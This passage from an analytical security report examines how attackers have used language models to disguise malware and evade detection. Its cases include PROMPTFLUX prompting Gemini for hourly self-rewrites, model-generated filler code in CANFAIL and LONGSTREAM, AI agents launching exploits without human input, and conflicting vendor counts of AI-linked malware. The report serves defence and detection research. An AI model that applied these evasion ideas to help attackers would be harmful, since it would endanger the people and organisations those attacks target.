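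Microsoft blocked the campaign anyway, mostly through signals unrelated to how the code looked. The emails had the same address as sender and recipient, with the real targets hidden in blind copy. The script led to a domain that Microsoft already associated with phishing, and the page there tracked its visitors' browsers. Microsoft had not seen this kind of obfuscation before, but it treated any obfuscation as a warning sign. A rewrite that passes for ordinary code, as in Unit 42's experiment, might not have triggered that last warning.

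This attack was deployed, but there is no sign that it evaded detection. Microsoft did not say how many emails it blocked or whether any got through, and companies can report only the campaigns they notice.

It is also not certain that a language model wrote the disguise. Microsoft's analysts suspected it because the method was so unusual, then asked Security Copilot, the company's own AI tool, to assess the code. Copilot found it highly likely that a language model was involved and called the code "not something a human would typically write from scratch". It listed five indicators:

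- long descriptive names with random characters at the end
- an over-engineered structure
- generic comments in formal business language
- thorough but formulaic obfuscation
- two pieces of XML markup that were technically correct but unnecessary

Some of these signs are weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary obfuscation tools also put random characters in names, and drawing programs routinely add one of the two pieces of markup to SVG files. The comments are better evidence, since few criminals document their code in corporate marketing language. Microsoft did not report how often Copilot is wrong about authorship, and said only that the campaign "likely" used AI. Even so, the evidence is much stronger here than for the relabeled phishing page that Palo Alto Networks attributed to a language model.

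### PROMPTFLUX and malware that calls a model

PROMPTFLUX was a Windows script designed to ask Gemini, Google's language model, for new code that antivirus software would miss. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) dates its discovery to early June 2025. The script itself contained the requests to Gemini, so the model's role is clear from the code. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour.

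The developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the program's old code with the new, and had left other features unfinished. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the program could not compromise a victim's computer, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. The group could not identify the developer, but the file names resembled the lures that financially motivated criminals use.

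PROMPTFLUX might not have worked well even if it had been finished. Unit 42's system checked its new code and tested it against a detector, but Google does not describe PROMPTFLUX as doing either. The program relied on instructing the model to keep the essential parts. If 95% of rewrites worked and a broken one stopped the program, a copy that rewrote itself every hour would have a 29% chance of still running after a day (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29). It would also need constant access to a service whose owner could cut it off.

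According to the summary of the same 2025 report, attackers were deploying AI-enabled malware "in active operations". That was true of PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, but neither used a model to disguise its code. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It used a language model to generate commands for gathering documents and system information. QUIETVAULT, which is written in JavaScript, stole developers' access tokens and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

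Google has described a later program, HONESTCUE, in two different ways. In February 2026 it called HONESTCUE an experiment in having Gemini generate code that downloads and runs further malware. In May it said that HONESTCUE prompted Gemini for ways to disguise a script, which is almost word for word how it had described PROMPTFLUX the year before. One of the two descriptions may be a mix-up, so HONESTCUE is weak evidence that attackers used language models to disguise code.

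### Camouflage code in attacks on Ukraine

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* provides clearer evidence that attackers have used language models to disguise malware in real attacks. Attackers with suspected links to Russia used two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organizations. Both contained large amounts of inert code, probably generated by a language model, to make the malicious part harder to find.

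Comments in CANFAIL's source code marked certain blocks as unused. The attackers had apparently asked a language model for filler and left its comments in place. LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, contained plausible administrative code unrelated to that purpose, including 32 checks for whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

Adding dead code to malware is an old technique. A language model can produce filler that looks more natural and differs each time, but these attackers made poor use of that ability. A comment that labels code as unused helps an analyst skip it, and 32 repetitions of the same odd query could serve as a signature. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not report whether the filler got either program past a security product.

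The 2024 warning was mainly about criminals, but CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM don't appear to be the work of ordinary criminals. The phishing campaign and PROMPTFLUX probably were, but Microsoft blocked the campaign, and PROMPTFLUX was unfinished.

### Speed before stealth

Criminals used language models heavily in 2026, but the most prominent cases did not involve disguising code. According to CyberInsider, Google reported in September that a financially motivated attacker had built and launched a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. The attacker used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to scan for weaknesses and fix errors. The operation collected thousands of credentials. Google considered the speed new, but not the hacking techniques. The agents ran inside another victim's cloud account, so their traffic came from legitimate addresses,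 which may have helped them avoid notice without rewriting malware.

Google described a more autonomous attack in November. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. Such tools gain speed but leave conspicuous traces. Markovic (2026) adds in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one system, without human input, attacked flaws that already had patches. An attacker who can quickly reach many unpatched machines may not care much about being noticed later.

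VOLTA, another criminal program from that month, steals data from Windows computers and then uses several language models to rank the data by how much money it could bring in (The Hacker News, *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims*, 2026).

Code written for a single attack can also evade detection without anyone trying to disguise it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an attack on 3 June that the security company Huntress investigated. The intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script to map the organization's network. The script's title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests a long conversation with a chatbot. SC Media points out that signatures cannot match a script that exists only once, which is a sensible argument for behavioral analysis. However,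 the article does not report that a scanner missed the script, so this is another deployed attack in which evasion was plausible but not demonstrated.

### Two counts of AI-linked malware

Individual cases cannot show how common such malware is. Two security companies have tried to count it, and their numbers seem hard to reconcile. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found only 12 samples on customers' machines, while Arctic Wolf counted more than 22,000 files.

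| | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 405 | 22,331 |
| Reason for including a file | Any link to AI, even just a brand name | A match with rules for signs of AI use |
| Sources | The company's sandbox, VirusTotal and published research | Several malware repositories |
| Period | December 2024 to June 2025 for endpoint data | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Main result | 12 files appeared on customers' machines | Signature-based antivirus missed 39% at the time of collection |

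Arctic Wolf counted files submitted to a repository, whether or not anybody had used them in an attack. Unit 42 started with a much smaller collection and checked which files had appeared on computers running its parent company's security software. Most had not. Many were research demonstrations, some of which could attack only the machine they ran on or a private network. Others came from security teams testing their own defenses. A third group was ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

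All 12 samples on customers' machines raised alerts, and Unit 42 concluded that the AI component "does not evade detection", but these samples are a narrow basis for that conclusion. Eight of them (seven according to the text, but eight in the list of samples) belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family that researchers believe criminals wrote partly with a language model. Unit 42 included another file because it arrived alongside lures that used AI brand names. Unit 42 did not describe any of the 12 as an existing script that a language model had rewritten.

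The perfect detection rate also partly reflects how the team chose the files. The 405 samples included only files that somebody had already recognized as malware linked to AI, so the test is weak evidence of how much such malware goes undetected.

Unit 42 published the report in August 2026, but its endpoint data end in June 2025, before most of the attacks described above. Unit 42 did not say when it had collected the 405 samples. Any that first appeared after June 2025 could not have shown up in the endpoint data, which would make AI-linked malware look rarer in practice than it was.

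Arctic Wolf's count may be too high because its rules can match harmless files. The rules detect traces such as emoji, very long comments and stored keys for AI services. The two emoji rules alone account for 39% of the matches, but harmless scripts can contain emoji too, and repositories receive plenty of harmless files. The company calls the whole collection malware, but its analysts selected only 92 files for manual study, and they chose those for variety and novelty rather than at random. Some files in the collection could not run because the model-written code relied on a component that didn't exist.

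Arctic Wolf's 39% figure, about 8,700 files that no signature-based product flagged, is hard to interpret. The company takes it as a sign of evasion or newly written code, which is probably right for many files, but others may have been harmless or broken. Arctic Wolf gave no comparable figure for new malware without signs of AI, so the 39% isn't evidence that using a language model made files harder to detect. The company could link only 1.4% of the files, around 310, to known attackers or targeted attacks.

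### Why 88% and 12 out of 12 can both be right

In 2024 Unit 42 reversed a detector's verdict on 88% of scripts, and in 2026 it wrote that AI does not help malware evade detection. The two results come from different tests. The 2024 study tested one static detector on scripts tuned to evade it. The 2026 result covered a whole set of defenses on customers' computers, including behavioral analysis, and malware that nobody is known to have tuned this way.

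Recipe Lister, one of the 12 samples, shows how the layers work together. It was an installer that posed as an app for finding recipes, and static detection did not flag it at first because it carried a valid digital signature. It was flagged because few of the customers' computers had software from that signer and because the file's contents were almost perfectly random, which suggests packing or encryption. The company's cloud sandbox then ran the file, identified it as malicious and triggered a block. According to Unit 42, the installer appeared at more than 50 organizations and never ran successfully on a protected machine.

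High entropy helped expose Recipe Lister, but the scripts Unit 42 rewrote in 2024 kept their entropy close to that of the originals. Scripts rewritten that way would have got past an entropy check much more easily than the sandbox, because they still behaved as before. The 2026 data show only that these 12 files did not get past every layer of detection, so the claim that AI "does not evade detection" is too broad.

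Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests support the same conclusion. Its product blocked most of the samples before they could run, and behavioral monitoring detected others when they tried to steal passwords or contact a server. Arctic Wolf gave no exact success rate, and like Unit 42, it was testing products it sells.

Endpoint defenses are less suited to phishing pages, the main subject of the 2024 study. A phishing page only has to show a form, whereas ransomware has to change files on a computer. The victim types in the password voluntarily, so software that watches for suspicious programs may not detect anything wrong.

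In January 2026 Unit 42 presented a proof of concept in which a harmless-looking page got its phishing code from a language model only after a visitor opened it. The team recommended behavioral analysis inside the browser, where a defense can examine the page as the victim sees it.

A defense inside the browser would be useful even if criminals never adopted the method. Unit 42 reports that 36% of the malicious pages it detects each day already assemble some of their code while running. Such a defense can also detect what happens after a real person clicks a button. Unit 42 did not report how often it succeeds or how many legitimate pages it blocks. Palo Alto Networks sells a browser with this protection.

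### Recognizing code written by a model

All these counts depend on recognizing what a language model wrote. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviews Lindsay Kaye, who heads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. Kaye looks for a tidy comment above every function, log messages in the same careful style, and emoji, but warns that not all code with these features comes from a model. Compiling a program also removes its comments, and it is hard to tell whether a person or a model devised an unusual way of disguising code.

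Language-model use should be easier to detect in JavaScript than in compiled malware because scripts keep their comments by default, but attackers can easily remove them, and standard minification tools do so automatically. As developers write more legitimate code with language models, the remaining signs of model use will also become less useful for telling whether a script is malicious.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that criminals had planned a large-scale attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Their script contained an invented severity score, a rating that experts normally assign after reviewing a flaw. Such a score is stronger evidence of a language model than style is, because models often make up such details and a criminal has little reason to. The score and the script's textbook style gave Google high confidence that a model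 had helped. Google's discovery may have stopped the attack before it began.

A good rewrite like those in Unit 42's experiment might leave none of these traces. No analyst would attribute the single-letter variable name in the published example to a chatbot. If criminals have used this method successfully, their scripts may already be in the collections, labeled as ordinary phishing or not labeled as malicious at all. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that criminals aren't using the method.

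Companies that run language models could find some of this activity in their records, because a criminal who uses their service has to send them the script. But a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves them no such record, and *LLMalMorph* showed that an openly available model can already produce working variants of malware.
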